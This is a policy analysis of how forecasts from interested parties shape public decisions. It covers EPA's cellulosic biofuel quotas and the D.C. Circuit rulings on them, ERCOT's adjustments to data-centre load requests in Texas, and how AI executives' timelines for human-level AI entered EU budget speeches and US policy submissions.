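| 2010 | 100 | 5.0 | 0 |
| 2011 | 250 | 6.6 | 0 |
| 2012 | 500 | 8.65 | Left blank in the ruling of January 2013 |
| 2013 | 1,000 | 6 | 0.81 |

The law counts gallons by their energy content relative to ethanol, while the court's table counts physical gallons. The 8.65 million gallons for 2012 equal 10.45 million on the law's measure, a small difference compared with the gaps between the table's figures.

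### How producers' plans became a quota

For the 2012 quota, EPA tracked more than 100 biofuel plants and picked those most likely to sell fuel that year. It looked at their funding, construction schedules and production targets, and added up the companies' projections to get a draft figure. In the final rule EPA projected 8.65 million gallons and EIA 6.9 million, although both used the same list of plants. Most of the difference came from start dates. EPA used the dates the owners gave, while EIA assumed that any commercial plant would produce 25% of its capacity in its first year, and any pilot plant 10%.

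EPA's *Brief for Respondent* (2012) explains the agency's estimate for a plant that INEOS Bio was building in Florida, with a capacity of 8 million gallons a year. EIA's rule gave an estimate of 2 million gallons. INEOS Bio expected to start on 1 May, which left eight months of the year. If the plant made 2 million gallons during a six-month start-up and then ran at full rate for two months, it would produce 3.33 million, so EPA considered 3 million reasonable. A three-month delay would have removed both full-rate months and one month of the start-up. For 2013, EPA expected at most 1 million gallons from the same plant.

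EPA reviewed the companies' figures before using them. When a Michigan firm initially forecast 500,000 to 900,000 gallons, EPA chose the low end because nobody had proved the technology at commercial scale. EIA treated the same plant as a pilot and would have counted 90,000 gallons.

EPA argued that it had no better source than the companies. A plant's start date depends on its financing, hiring and supplies, and the company knows most about these. Even if EPA inspected every site and audited every company's records, it would still need the company's plans to predict when production would begin. EIA relied on much the same information, and its projection of 3.9 million gallons for 2011 was also wrong. The American Petroleum Institute, the oil industry's trade association, wanted EPA to count only plants that had already run for three months. That would have protected refiners but missed every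 new plant that succeeded.

### The court's objection

The Institute sued over the 2012 quota, and in January 2013 the federal appeals court in Washington, known as the D.C. Circuit, rejected EPA's projection. The court accepted that EPA could use information from producers, whom it called an "almost inevitable source of information", and that EPA could depart from EIA's estimate. It objected to how EPA had used the information. EPA had written in the 2012 rule that it balanced the uncertainty of its projection against "the objective of promoting growth in the industry", and that a lower figure could depress the market for the fuel.

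Congress had asked for the "projected volume", which the court read as a prediction of what would happen. Congress had also let EPA lower the quota so that refiners would not have to buy more fuel than anyone made, or pay for failing to buy it. A deliberately high projection defeated that purpose.

EPA's policy also put pressure on the wrong companies, because refiners could not make a cellulosic plant succeed. Courts had previously let EPA set standards that required new technology, such as cleaner diesel engines, but in those cases the industry under pressure could develop the technology itself. Williams paraphrased EPA's policy as "Do a good job, cellulosic fuel producers. If you fail, we'll fine your customers." The court held that EPA's method had to take "neutral aim at accuracy".

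A footnote in the ruling defines the fault more exactly as choosing a method whose expected overestimates exceed its expected underestimates. Suppose a new plant has a 20% chance of making 8 million gallons next year and an 80% chance of making none. A projection of 1.6 million is neutral, because the expected overestimate (0.8 × 1.6) and the expected underestimate (0.2 × 6.4) are both 1.28 million. A projection of 3 million has an expected overestimate of 2.4 million and an expected underestimate of only 1 million. But even the neutral projection will be too high four times out of five. A run of overestimates is therefore weaker evidence of bias than it looks, at least when there are only a few plants.

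### Promoting a technology and forecasting it

EPA had a serious argument for tilting towards high quotas. A quota based on expected production can help bring that production about, because investors are more willing to pay for a plant if somebody has to buy the fuel. A biotechnology trade group told EPA that the programme gave investors this confidence. If EPA cuts the quota every year to what producers can already make, investors have much less reason to rely on a target of 16 billion gallons.

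But a new plant takes more than a year to build, so a projection for the following year comes too late to help finance one. A higher projection can mainly help plants that are nearly finished. Producers benefit even from a quota that only matches expected supply. In 2019, when EPA was aiming for a neutral projection, cellulosic certificates sold for an average of $1.30, compared with $0.43 for certificates from the wider class of advanced biofuels.

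EPA also argued that refiners faced a limited, predictable cost. Whenever it lowered the quota, it had to sell refiners credits that they could use instead of fuel, at a price set by formula. At the 2019 price of $1.77, credits for the entire 2012 quota would have cost about $18 million. That is a small sum for the oil industry, but refiners would have been paying it because other companies had failed. If Congress wanted to support those companies, it could subsidize them openly without altering the forecast.

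Even a neutral projection depended on producers' information, which was no more reliable than before. EPA based its 2013 projection of 6 million gallons on two companies, with KiOR accounting for more than 80% of it. In May 2013 KiOR had forecast 3 to 5 million physical gallons. EPA completed the rule on 6 August, and two days later KiOR cut its forecast to 1 to 2 million. Refiners asked EPA to reconsider, and in 2014 it replaced the projection with actual production of 810,185 gallons, which was 14% of the projection (the *realization rate*). EPA promised refunds to refiners who had bought more credits than they needed.

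### The percentile method

EPA then developed a method that assumed producers would fall short. The D.C. Circuit describes it in *Americans for Clean Energy v. EPA* (2017), a case about the quotas for 2014 to 2016. By then EPA also counted biogas, which comes from landfills, sewage works and farm waste, as cellulosic biofuel when vehicles ran on it. The 2016 projection had five steps:

1. EPA listed the plants that could produce commercial volumes in the coming year.
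2. It separated liquid fuels from biogas, and new producers from those with a record of steady production.
3. It set a range for each plant. The low end was the plant's output over the latest 12 months, or zero for a plant that had produced nothing. The high end assumed that the plant would start on its expected date and reach full capacity six months later. If the company's own forecast was lower, EPA used that instead.
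4. It added up the ranges in each group.
5. It chose a point in each group's range: 25% of the way up for new liquid-fuel plants, 50% for proven ones, 50% for new biogas plants and 75% for proven ones.

EPA called these points percentiles, though, as the court noted, it used the word in an unusual sense. EPA's "25th percentile" is a quarter of the way from the low end of the range to the high end, not the point below which output has a 25% chance of falling.

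One example is Red Rock Biofuels, which was building a plant in Oregon to turn wood waste into diesel and jet fuel. EPA's rule for 2020 (EPA, 2020) lists the plant's capacity as 15 million gallons a year, or 1.25 million a month, with production starting in the first quarter of 2020. EPA uses the middle month of the quarter, so its calculation starts in February. From February through July, output would rise steadily from zero to full capacity, averaging half of capacity and totaling 3.75 million gallons. From August through December, the plant would run at full capacity and make 6.25 million gallons. The high end of the range is therefore 10 million gallons, and the low end is zero.

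At the 25% EPA used for new plants in 2016, the projection would be 2.5 million gallons. By 2020 EPA had cut the percentage to 9%, which gives 0.9 million. If the company had forecast only 6 million gallons, the high end of the range would drop to 6 million and the projection, at 9%, to 0.54 million. EPA keeps the real ranges for individual plants confidential and applies the percentage to the whole group, so that one company's failure matters less.

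### From judgement to measurement

EPA chose the first percentages by judging how risky each technology was. For the 2018 quota onwards, it calculated the percentages for liquid fuels from past results, much as the Texas grid operator later did with data-centre requests. For each year, EPA worked out which point in the range would have given the right answer. These are the results in EPA's 2020 rule, in millions of gallons, with part of the 2019 output estimated:

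| Year | New plants: range | Output | Point in range | Proven plants: range | Output | Point in range |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2016 | 0 to 76 | 1.06 | 1% | 2 to 5 | 3.28 | 43% |
| 2017 | 0 to 33 | 8.79 | 27% | 3.5 to 7 | 3.02 | −14% |
| 2018 | 0 to 47 | 2.87 | 6% | 7 to 24 | 7.74 | 4% |
| 2019 | 0 to 10 | 0 | 0% | 14 to 44 | 15.51 | 5% |
| Average | | | 9% | | | 10% |

EPA used the two averages for 2020. The range was 0 to 30 million gallons for new plants and 10 to 36 million for proven plants, so EPA projected about 3 million gallons from new plants and 13 million from proven ones. The 2016 percentages would have given a total almost twice as high.

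The percentage that matched actual production turned out to be nearly the same for proven plants as for new ones, although EPA had originally set it twice as high for proven plants. Proven plants were still more reliable, because their range started from the previous year's output rather than zero. At 10%, a proven plant will probably make slightly more than it did last year, while a new plant will make only a tenth of the fuel hoped for.

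The averages cover only four years, and 2017 accounts for most of the figure for new plants, which would be about 2% without that year. EPA gave each year equal weight so that years with large projections would not dominate. Adding up the four years before calculating the percentages would have given about 8% for new plants and 6% for proven ones. These differences are small compared with the correction from 25% or 50%, so even a rough measurement was much better than the original judgement.

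### What the courts accepted in 2017 and 2019

Refiners also challenged the new method, and lost in the D.C. Circuit in 2017. They argued that producers' start dates had proved unreliable. "Perhaps so," the court answered, but EPA had investigated each plant and placed the new ones low in their range. The court also accepted the six-month start-up period because it affected only the optimistic end of the range. EPA had supported that period with the example of one company that had reached full capacity in six months. The rule about neutral aim prohibited deliberate bias, but EPA could still meet it with an inaccurate forecast if its method was reasonable and explained.

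In *Alon Refining Krotz Springs, Inc. v. Environmental Protection Agency* (D.C. Circuit, 2019), refiners said that the method used for the 2017 quota chronically overestimated production. The court disagreed because, according to the figures EPA had when it made the rule, the agency's estimate had been 34% too low for the last quarter of 2015 and 16% too high for 2016.

Those figures combine liquid fuels with biogas, which made up about 90% of the 2016 projection. For liquid fuels alone, EPA projected 23 million gallons in 2016 and producers made 4.3 million. EPA expected 19 million gallons from new plants, which made about 1 million. The refiners were right about the untested technology, but errors in the liquid fuel projection had little effect on the total quota.

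### How EPA projects the volumes now

For biogas, EPA stopped using ranges in 2018 and projected production from the industry's recent growth rate instead. Usable production in 2018 was 303 million gallons and output was growing by 37.9% a year, so two years of growth at that rate gave a projection of 577 million gallons for 2020. EPA warned that this method might fail once biogas supplied nearly all the vehicles that run on natural gas, because only gas used as transport fuel counts towards the quota.

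EPA based the quotas for 2023 to 2025 on growth in production of renewable natural gas. It forecast production fairly well but neglected uptake, and there were too few vehicles to use all the gas that producers could make. The refiners' trade association AFPM (2024) complained that the 2024 quota of 1.09 billion gallons far exceeded production. EPA later waived part of that quota and cut the 2025 quota from 1.38 billion gallons to 1.21 billion.

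In its April 2026 rule, EPA therefore starts with demand. It estimates how much natural gas vehicles will use in 2026 and 2027, and counts 97% of it as biogas, the share California has reached. It compares this with production, which it expects to grow by 24% a year, and finds that demand is still the tighter limit. The law now requires EPA to set cellulosic quotas it does not expect to need to waive. EPA also set quotas for two years instead of three, because longer projections are more likely to need correcting.

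The rule also counts ethanol from the fibre in corn kernels, which existing ethanol plants can make with little new equipment. EPA assumes that 90% of plants will take part and that 1% of their ethanol will come from fibre. For every 10 billion gallons of corn ethanol, that gives 90 million gallons of cellulosic fuel. Some companies claim they can reach 1.5%, which would give 135 million, but EPA uses the average that registered plants have reported. The 90% figure is less well supported because it depends on plants that have yet to join.

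EPA projects no production of other cellulosic fuels, including the kind Red Rock planned to make from wood, because no American producer has sustained it so far. If one of them succeeds by 2027, the quota will be slightly too low. For a plant's first year or two, that error probably does less harm than making refiners pay for fuel that does not exist.

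## Grid plans built on data-centre requests

A developer that asks a utility for 500 megawatts (MW) of power in 2029 is forecasting that it will have the land, money and computer chips by then, and that customers will want that much computing. Most analysts name AI as the main reason for the growth in data centres, so the developer is also guessing how quickly people and firms will adopt AI. A grid planner who adds the 500 MW to a load forecast accepts that guess, perhaps without noticing.

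Expert forecasts of data-centre growth vary widely. *Predicting the Unpredictable*, by Rosenberg, Goldberg and colleagues, cites rates from 5% to 15% a year between 2025 and 2035. At 5%, data centres would be 63% larger after ten years, and at 15% they would be about four times as large. Developers also change their minds. In March 2026 Data Center Dynamics reported that Oracle and OpenAI had dropped a plan to expand their site in Abilene, Texas, and that Meta was in talks to take the capacity.

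### From a request to the state's plan

The Electric Reliability Council of Texas (ERCOT) runs the grid for most of the state. The utilities that own the power lines report developers' requests to ERCOT, which adds them to its own forecast for homes, ordinary businesses and electric cars. It uses the total to plan new lines and to check whether the state will have enough generating capacity.

ERCOT used to count a large new user only if it had signed a contract. In 2023 a Texas law, House Bill 5066, required the state's regulator, the Public Utility Commission of Texas (PUCT), to also consider demand not backed by a signed contract when deciding whether the state needs a transmission line. ERCOT changed its rules to match. If a request has no signed agreement, a utility can now support it with an *officer letter*, in which one of the utility's executives attests that the request is viable.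 ERCOT has to accept the letter as reasonable.

Planners have good reason to count unsigned demand, because developers can now build large sites faster than planners can study and approve the lines to serve them. But an officer letter is weak evidence of that demand, because the executive who signs it relies largely on what the developer has told the utility, and regulated utilities generally earn a return on the lines they build. *Long-term Load Forecast for 2025*, by two ERCOT forecasters (Lamb and Morris, 2025), notes that ERCOT had limited data to verify these loads.

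The letters soon dominated the forecast. Vegas, Rickerson and Scheel (2025), in *Long-Term Load Forecast Update (2025-2031) and Methodology Changes*, told ERCOT's board that the number of requests for 2030 backed by officer letters had risen from 92 to 281 in a year. Some of the increase came from better reporting, since 17 utilities replied instead of seven. The forecast for data-centre demand in 2030 rose from about 30 gigawatts (GW) to 78 GW. The forecast for total demand in 2031 was 218 GW, compared with Texas's record peak of 85.5 GW at the time.

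Figures like these can make a grid look close to failure. ERCOT's first supply report under the new rules implied that in summer 2026 the state would have 6.2% less capacity than it needed at the most difficult hour, with high demand and little wind or sun. When that summer came, ERCOT put the risk of having to declare an emergency on a July evening below 1%.

### The 2025 adjustment

In April 2025 ERCOT began to correct the utilities' figures using past results, as EPA had done with its percentiles for biofuel plants. It made three changes:

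1. It moved the start date of every new large user back by 180 days. Users due to start between 2022 and 2024 had been about 220 days late on average.
2. It cut requests from data centres, other than cryptocurrency mines, to 49.8%. Data centres due in those years had used that share of the power they requested, even at their peak.
3. It cut all requests backed by officer letters to 55.4%, the share of such projects due in 2024 that had connected by February 2025.

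Vegas and colleagues did not explain why they used 180 days when the observed delay was 220 days. ERCOT's *Long-Term Hourly Peak Demand and Energy Forecast* (2025) gives 180 days as the observed average, so ERCOT's documents are inconsistent.

The 55.4% figure mixes late projects with those that will never connect. A project due at the start of August 2024 that ran 220 days late would have connected in March 2025, just too late to count. Because ERCOT also moved the start dates, it may have corrected for the same delays twice.

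ERCOT changed the method again for transmission planning. It dropped the 180-day delay and counted every signed contract in full (Haesler, 2025, *2025 RTP Load Update*). A 100 MW data centre with only an officer letter counts as 100 × 0.554 × 0.498 = 27.6 MW. The table shows how ERCOT would treat four different 100 MW requests.

| Request for 100 MW | April 2025 forecast | Transmission planning, June 2025 |
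|---|---|---|
| Data centre, signed contract | 49.8 MW, 180 days late | 100 MW, on the requested date |
| Data centre, officer letter | 27.6 MW, 180 days late | 27.6 MW, on the requested date |
| Factory, signed contract | 100 MW, 180 days late | 100 MW, on the requested date |
| Factory, officer letter | 55.4 MW, 180 days late | 55.4 MW, on the requested date |

One column counts a contracted data centre at twice the size the other does. The evidence for halving it came from data centres that were already running, most of which had presumably signed contracts too. ERCOT may have wanted lines that could carry all the power a customer had a right to use. That is a reason to plan cautiously, but it doesn't make customers any more likely to use all of it.

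ERCOT needed permission from its regulator, PUCT, to plan with anything other than the utilities' figures. PUCT gave it on 5 June 2025, for one year, and the forecast for 2031 fell from 218 GW to about 150 GW. S&P Global (2025) reports that one commissioner, Courtney Hjaltman, had tried to apply ERCOT's percentages herself and got different results. "I don't know what math ERCOT is working with," she told its representative. The special treatment of contracts may explain the difference. Hjaltman still voted for the exception, which passed unanimously.

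ERCOT was much more sceptical when forecasting its own revenue from the fee it charges on the energy customers use. It counted officer letters at 20% and delayed every new large user by a year. That forecast includes only about 10% of the energy that the same 100 MW data centre would use at full power. ERCOT said it wanted a conservative funding base. An agency can reasonably use a low forecast for revenue and a high one for power lines, because a shortage of either is worse than a surplus. But it should start from one best estimate and show the safety margin separately, so that others can see how much of each forecast is caution rather than evidence.

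### How much a small sample can support

By February 2025, ERCOT had approved 2,805 MW for the data centres in its sample, and the most they had used was 1,397 MW, or 49.8% (Butler, 2025, *ERCOT Forecasting Large Load Behavior in Operations*). Butler's slide gives the highest utilization as 50.2%, but that is the unused share.

ERCOT applied this percentage to utilities' forecasts of 78 GW of data-centre demand in 2030, about 28 times the capacity in the sample. If the true share were 60% instead of 50%, demand would be almost 8 GW higher before any reduction for officer letters.

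The most obvious worry about ERCOT's figure is that the data centres were new and still filling up with equipment. Rosenberg and colleagues, including Lamb and Morris, tested this with records from 54 sites. Among sites with at least four and a half years of data, peak power use rose for a year or two and then levelled off at 40% to 50% of the approved amount, which supports ERCOT's figure. But those sites must have opened by early 2021, before the boom in generative AI, and only six of the 54 were large AI centres. Nobody yet knows whether AI centres will also leave half their approved power unused, and companies that have spent billions on chips have a strong reason to keep them running.

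The percentage also describes only existing data centres, so it can't show how many planned ones will be cancelled, and ERCOT had no separate correction for cancelled contracts. Rosenberg and colleagues point out that projects due between 2027 and 2032 have more time to run into trouble than those that opened from 2022 to 2024. AI centres might use more of their connections, which would raise demand, and more projects might fail, which would lower it. There is no reason to expect these effects to offset each other.

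Rosenberg and colleagues checked projects one by one, using permits, satellite images, news reports and interviews with developers. They examined 40 of the 244 requests in the utilities' log and concluded that these included most of the viable ones. Their forecast of data-centre demand stays close to ERCOT's 2025 forecast through 2027, then grows much more slowly. By 2035, they expect data centres and cryptocurrency mines to draw 14.1 GW when demand on the whole grid peaks. Project dates remain very uncertain even after careful checking. Their main estimate of installed capacity in 2027 is 35.8 GW, but it falls to 19.4 GW if projects run a year or two late and some fail.

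### Duplicate requests and Senate Bill 6

A developer that needs one site may request power at several and build wherever it can connect first. Suppose it wants 500 MW and applies to five utilities in the same state. Each utility sees one serious request, so an executive at each can honestly vouch for it in a letter. The state's forecast then rises by 2,500 MW, although the developer will add at most 500 MW of demand. Energy Central's *ERCOT's large load queue has nearly quadrupled in a single year* calls these duplicates "phantom" loads and attributes many of them to large technology companies comparing sites.

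A discount based on past results corrects for duplicate requests only if they are still as common as they were. That seems unlikely, because the queue of requests in Texas grew from 226 GW in late 2025 to 445.8 GW in April 2026. Utilities had submitted no studies for 321 GW of that total, and only 5.9 GW was running, according to ERCOT's monthly report for April 2026.

Senate Bill 6 (SB 6), which Governor Greg Abbott signed in June 2025, tries to prevent duplicate requests. Its rules for large users have a general threshold of 75 MW. Developers now have to disclose any substantially similar requests, show that they control the site through a deed, lease or option, and provide financial security. *Recent Developments in Texas Data Center Interconnections* (Soos, 2026) puts the security at $50,000 per megawatt.

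For the developer with five requests, that means $125 million instead of $25 million. Whether this discourages duplicates depends on how much of the money the developer gets back when it withdraws. The largest technology companies could probably afford the deposits either way, so disclosure may do more to deal with their duplicates, because a planner who knows that five requests are for one project can count it once.

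### The 2026 forecast

SB 6 also led to new forecasting rules, and the first forecast under them was even less believable than earlier ones. In April 2026 ERCOT published a preliminary forecast of 367,790 MW for 2032, more than four times the demand record of 85,508 MW set in 2023. Large users accounted for over 250,000 MW of the forecast, according to ABC13's *As data centers seek to tap Texas' energy*.

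ERCOT distrusted the figure from the start. In its announcement (2026), chief executive Pablo Vegas called the forecast "higher than expected future load growth". Utility Dive reported in April that the forecast put summer 2026 demand at 112,000 MW, while ERCOT itself expected 90,500 to 98,000 MW. Demand reached a record 91,000 MW on 22 July, and the forecast from three months earlier was 23% above that.

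Officials could have rejected the longer-range figures without knowing anything about data centres, because nobody could have supplied that much power in time. The forecast had demand growing by 166 GW between 2026 and 2029. Texas added almost 25 GW of wind and solar capacity in the three years before April 2025, a period of rapid construction.

Texas Scorecard reports that the new rules let ERCOT ask for a correction based on "actual historical realization rates" or other credible, independent information. ERCOT's *Proposal to Adjust 2026 Long-Term Load Forecast* (2026) offered PUCT two methods. One would update the discount by checking how many of the computing projects reported by utilities in 2025 and due by 1 March 2026 had connected. The other would count projects according to how far they had advanced in Batch Zero, ERCOT's first joint study of all large requests.

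ERCOT recommended Batch Zero, and PUCT adopted it on 18 June. The forecast would include only *base load*, meaning projects mature enough to receive the power they asked for without another study. Vegas (2026), in *ERCOT Update*, gave lawmakers a preliminary count from late July:

| Status of request | Projects | GW |
|---|---|---|
| Eligible as base load | 150 | 65 |
| Eligible, base load or further study still to be decided | 49 | 25 |
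| Eligible for further study | 127 | 114 |
| Left out, no technical model submitted | 47 | 20 |
| Left out, no qualifying study | 315 | 274 |

Base load would therefore be between 65 and 90 GW, or 13% to 18% of everything requested. The projects eligible as base load averaged about 430 MW, roughly half the average for those eligible for further study or those without a qualifying study.

Batch Zero is more useful than an average discount for planning power lines, because it sorts projects by their progress, which helps planners decide where to build. Counting each 100 MW request as 27.6 MW may give the right statewide total across hundreds of projects, but it will be wrong at almost every site, because some data centres will open and others will not.

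The method has its own weaknesses. It counts base load at its full size, although past data centres used about half of what they requested. If the new ones do the same, they will use 32 to 45 GW rather than 65 to 90 GW. But a list closed in July 2026 also leaves out any project that applies later and opens by 2032. PUCT could have combined the methods by choosing projects with Batch Zero and then applying a measured rate of use, at least when estimating how much generation the state needs.

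Texas still has no corrected figure. On 3 August Abbott ordered an audit of all data centres seeking to connect, and ERCOT stopped approving connections for those of 75 MW or more. At the time, 17 data centres and cryptocurrency mines, with a combined peak of 6,608 MW, had completed every step except approval. PUCT allowed ERCOT to miss its deadline for sorting the requests, and in September ERCOT issued conditional classifications that developers could lose if they failed the checks. ERCOT is asking for evidence such as contracts and equipment orders, and inspecting some sites. It planned to file its findings on 10 December, a week before a PUCT meeting, and recommended waiting for the final classifications before publishing the forecast (ERCOT, 2026).

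The dispute has also disrupted ordinary planning. With PUCT's approval, ERCOT skipped its 2026 regional transmission plan so that its transmission planners could work on Batch Zero, and skipped its May report on power supplies because it lacked a credible forecast.

### Who pays for too much and too little

In December 2025 ERCOT approved about $9 billion of transmission projects, partly because of growth in large users. If the data centres do not come, other customers will probably pay for much of the unused capacity. Texas has traditionally divided transmission costs according to how much power customers draw at the busiest moment of each summer month. Butler shows that cryptocurrency miners cut their use at those moments, which shifts some of their share of the costs to other customers.

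Other customers can take up the unused lines, but slowly. ERCOT expects demand from ordinary homes and businesses to grow by about 1.2% a year. At that rate, a grid with a peak of 85 GW would need around 18 years to absorb 20 GW of surplus, and only if the growth happened near the new lines.

Too little capacity can be worse. If demand outgrows supply, everyone faces higher prices and possibly blackouts. Developers also lose money while they wait. *Texas Audit Could Delay 49.8 GW of Data Center Load* (Patel, 2026) reports an estimate by the research firm BloombergNEF that the audit could cost projects up to $15 billion. That cost would fall mainly on developers and their investors, while customers pay the $9 billion for lines through their bills, so the two figures aren't directly comparable.

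SB 6 makes shortages somewhat less dangerous for households by letting ERCOT cut power to certain large users in an emergency. ERCOT has built a control-room system to do this, starting with users beside existing power stations. If the system works, data centres will bear more of any shortage caused by underestimating their demand, which weakens the argument for building enough capacity to meet every request.

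So far the inflated forecasts have cost Texas more in planning than in unused lines, and the largest costs may still be avoidable. Oncor, a major Texas utility, told analysts in August that its $47.5 billion investment plan included nothing for Batch Zero projects and would not until at least 2027, according to Utility Dive.

Ohio has gone further in making developers bear the risk. After the utility AEP Ohio introduced fees and binding contracts, only about 19% of the demand that developers had first shown interest in remained. That is close to the 13% to 18% that may qualify as base load in Texas, although the two states filtered requests differently. Developers in Ohio may also have to pay for capacity they reserve but never use, which gives them a reason to request less.

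## How AI companies' timelines enter public policy

Texas planners could compare developers' requests with data centres that had already opened, but officials have no similar record for checking forecasts of human-level AI. Even so, AI companies' predicted dates for it have appeared in a speech on the EU budget, advice to the White House and testimony to Congress. Most of the measures that governments later adopted would have made sense without a predicted date.

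### From three chief executives to a budget speech

In May 2025, European Commission president Ursula von der Leyen told the EU's annual budget conference that when governments negotiated the current budget, they had not expected AI to come close to human reasoning until about 2050. "Now we expect this to happen already next year," she added. She gave no source for either date and did not explain what approaching human reasoning would involve (von der Leyen, 2025, *Speech by President von der Leyen at the Annual EU Budget Conference*).

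Von der Leyen had been more careful three months earlier in Paris, where she said, "Some expect models that will approach human reasoning within a year's time" (*Speech by President von der Leyen at the Artificial Intelligence Action Summit*, 2025). Because she attributed the forecast to "some", listeners could ask whose it was. By May the expectation sounded like the Commission's own, and the deadline had moved from February 2026 to any time that year.

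The Irish Council for Civil Liberties (ICCL), a campaign group, used the EU's freedom of information rules to request the documents behind the sentence. According to Combs in *Ursula von der Leyen urged to retract AI comments on superintelligence*, the Commission eventually supplied its sources and quotations. They were statements by Dario Amodei of Anthropic, Sam Altman of OpenAI and Jensen Huang of Nvidia, which makes the chips that most AI developers use.

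All three men had a commercial interest in the claim. Amodei and Altman were raising money to build the systems they described. Huang's interest was more directly tied to EU spending, because von der Leyen had also announced plans in Paris for very large computing centres, which would need chips like Nvidia's.

### The scientists' letter and the Commission's reply

On 10 November 2025 ICCL published an open letter in which scientists from Europe and North America asked von der Leyen to withdraw the statement. It had 73 signatures that day, according to MLex's *European Commission asked by 73 scientists to withdraw 'AI hype' statement* (2025), and more than 200 a week later. The signatories called the executives' claims "marketing statements driven by profit-motive and ideology" (quoted in peberanek's *AI a velká očekávání (4)*, 2025). They argued that von der Leyen damaged Europe's reputation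 for reliable science and helped to inflate a speculative bubble by repeating such claims unchecked. CADE's *Scientists urge European Commission to retract “unscientific” AI claims* adds that they wanted the Commission to assess future claims rigorously and have access to independent scientific advice.

The letter's criticism of the Commission's procedure is stronger than its criticism of the forecast. A financial interest is a good reason to discount a claim, but it doesn't show that the claim is false, and these executives could see unreleased models that the signatories could not. The signatories also complained that the claims did not rest on "empirical evidence and formal proof", but nobody can formally prove a forecast, and a government that waited for proof would act too late. The Commission could easily, though, have asked researchers with no financial interest in the answer. Von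 der Leyen could just as easily have said that the heads of three AI companies expected human-like reasoning in 2026, so that her listeners could discount the date themselves.

A Commission spokesperson replied that the Commission was "not predicting human-level AI next year", only observing that progress was faster than older forecasts had suggested. According to RTÉ's *Scientists call on EU Commission President to withdraw AI comment*, the spokesperson added that responsible planning meant "preparing for different scenarios" rather than holding to forecasts made five or ten years ago.

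This is a sound planning method, close to what the National Academies recommend to transport agencies that cannot predict when self-driving cars will arrive. But it describes the speech poorly, because von der Leyen gave a single date and said "we expect". The spokesperson could fairly say that approaching human reasoning is a lower bar than human-level AI, but without a definition nobody can tell how much lower, or check at the end of 2026 whether the Commission was right.

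ICCL also complained to the European Ombudsman, who investigates poor administration in EU bodies, that a Commission reply to a request for documents contained at least one link generated by ChatGPT, OpenAI's chatbot. RTÉ's *ICCL files complaint against European Commission over use of ChatGPT* quotes the Commission's answer that staff use AI in their daily work with "always human oversight". One link is a small matter, but an agency that judges an AI company's claims should at least know when that company's product has helped write its replies.

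### What in the EU budget depended on the date

Von der Leyen used the date to argue for a more flexible budget. She said that the EU allocates 90% of its current budget in advance and that the tools for moving money later amount to less than 4%. Her first example of a change that planners had failed to foresee was AI, and her second was natural disasters, for which she gave no dates. She also said it was impossible to determine where innovation would lead by the end of the next budget period. That uncertainty is a better argument for flexibility than any date, because if officials knew when a technology would arrive, they could allocate the money in advance.

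The formal proposal followed in July. The European Commission's *A dynamic EU Budget for the priorities of the future* (2025) justifies flexibility by citing recent crises, high inflation and changing needs, and gives no date for human-level AI. The Commission proposed fewer programmes, more money left unallocated at the start, and reserves that it could redirect. It also proposed that it could borrow in a severe crisis and lend the money to member states, if the Council and the European Parliament agreed.

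Under one of the proposals, the Commission would assume inflation of 2% a year when setting spending limits, and switch to actual inflation if it fell below 1% or rose above 3%. This ties the budget to a forecast and sets out when to stop using it. The case for flexibility includes no similar rule tying money to progress in AI, and the proposal would be the same without the speech's sentence about AI.

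Flexibility also has drawbacks, since farmers, researchers and regional governments plan around money they expect to receive. A vivid date might persuade a hesitant government to accept those drawbacks, but it has little visible influence on the later negotiations. In November 2026 the governments considered a compromise that cut the Commission's proposal by 10% after inflation and foreign spending by 21%, according to The New Union Post's *Costa's 2028-2034 MFF nego box further cuts Global Europe* (2026).

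### Europe's AI gigafactories

The European Commission's *AI Continent Action Plan* (2025), published six weeks before the budget speech, included an expectation about AGI in its case for a particular investment. The plan said that the next generation of leading models should bring "a leap in capabilities, towards Artificial General Intelligence (AGI)", which it defined as AI that could handle highly complex and diverse tasks, "matching human capabilities". It gave no date or source for this expectation.

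The Commission planned up to five "gigafactories", computing centres with more than 100,000 advanced AI chips each. The largest of the EU's existing AI supercomputers had up to 25,000. The Commission hoped to raise €20 billion for the gigafactories, partly from private investors, and to invite formal bids in the last quarter of 2025.

The EU opened bidding on 30 July 2026, about seven months late, for up to seven AI gigafactories costing about €30 billion in total. Governments and the EU would pay roughly €10 billion and private investors the rest. Only about €1 billion was committed at the time, according to *Europe opens bidding for seven AI 'gigafactories'* (Stan, 2026). The sites should be working by mid-2028, and the stated reason for building them had become Europe's dependence on foreign technology, according to *EU opens call for seven 'gigafactories' to train AI technologies* (Euronews,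 2026).

Von der Leyen's date probably did not drive the project. If AI approached human reasoning during 2026, the gigafactories would open at least 18 months too late to help build it. A Commission that planned around 2026 would have rented computing power immediately or spent the money on preparing for AI's effects.

The size of the sites depends on a different forecast, the Commission's assumption that the best models would need far more computing power than before. The Commission acknowledged that better training methods had made models more efficient. If its assumption is wrong, Europe could still use the smaller centres for research and industry, but would struggle to justify seven centres with 100,000 chips each. Independence is also a weaker reason than it sounds because, Stan reports, the chips will still come from America.

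Two of the letter's signatories see more influence than this. In *AI Hype Is Steering EU Policy Off Course*, Shrishak and Birhane (2025) argue that the Commission has built the executives' speculation into its plans, and they quote the sentence about AGI. They are right about the wording, but their evidence on cost is less convincing. They cite an internal Commission chatbot costing about €7 million over three years, and nearly €200 million that the Commission paid Amazon and Microsoft for cloud services between 2020 and 2024. The chatbot's current usefulness to staff doesn't depend on when AGI arrives, and most of the cloud spending came before the speech. The EU's aim of tripling its data-centre capacity within five to seven years is a better example, because it is based on a forecast of how much AI people will use.

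### Company submissions to the White House

In the United States, companies submit their forecasts directly to the government. In February 2025 the White House asked the public for advice on a national AI plan, and more than 10,000 people and organisations replied.

Anthropic's submission, sent in March, was unusually specific. The company expected "powerful AI" in late 2026 or early 2027. It defined this as a system that matches the intellectual ability of a Nobel Prize winner in most disciplines, uses a computer as an office worker does, and works by itself for hours, days or even weeks. The system could also control laboratory equipment and robots through digital connections. An official could check most of these criteria, unlike the phrase "approach human reasoning".

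Anthropic asked for 50 gigawatts of new power for the AI industry by 2027, when it expected that training a single leading model would take about five gigawatts. Fifty gigawatts is about twice the wind and solar capacity that Texas, which builds quickly, added in three years. Anthropic also asked for government testing of AI models for security risks, stricter controls on chip exports and better security at AI laboratories.

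The government published *America's AI Action Plan* in July 2025. It promised faster environmental permits for data centres and power projects, opened federal land to them, and discouraged the early closure of power stations. It did not adopt the 50-gigawatt target. The plan also assigned a government centre to evaluate leading models for national-security risks, which was close to what Anthropic had asked for, and called for tighter enforcement of export controls. The overlap is weak evidence of influence, because many other companies wanted faster permits and officials had their own reasons to grant them.

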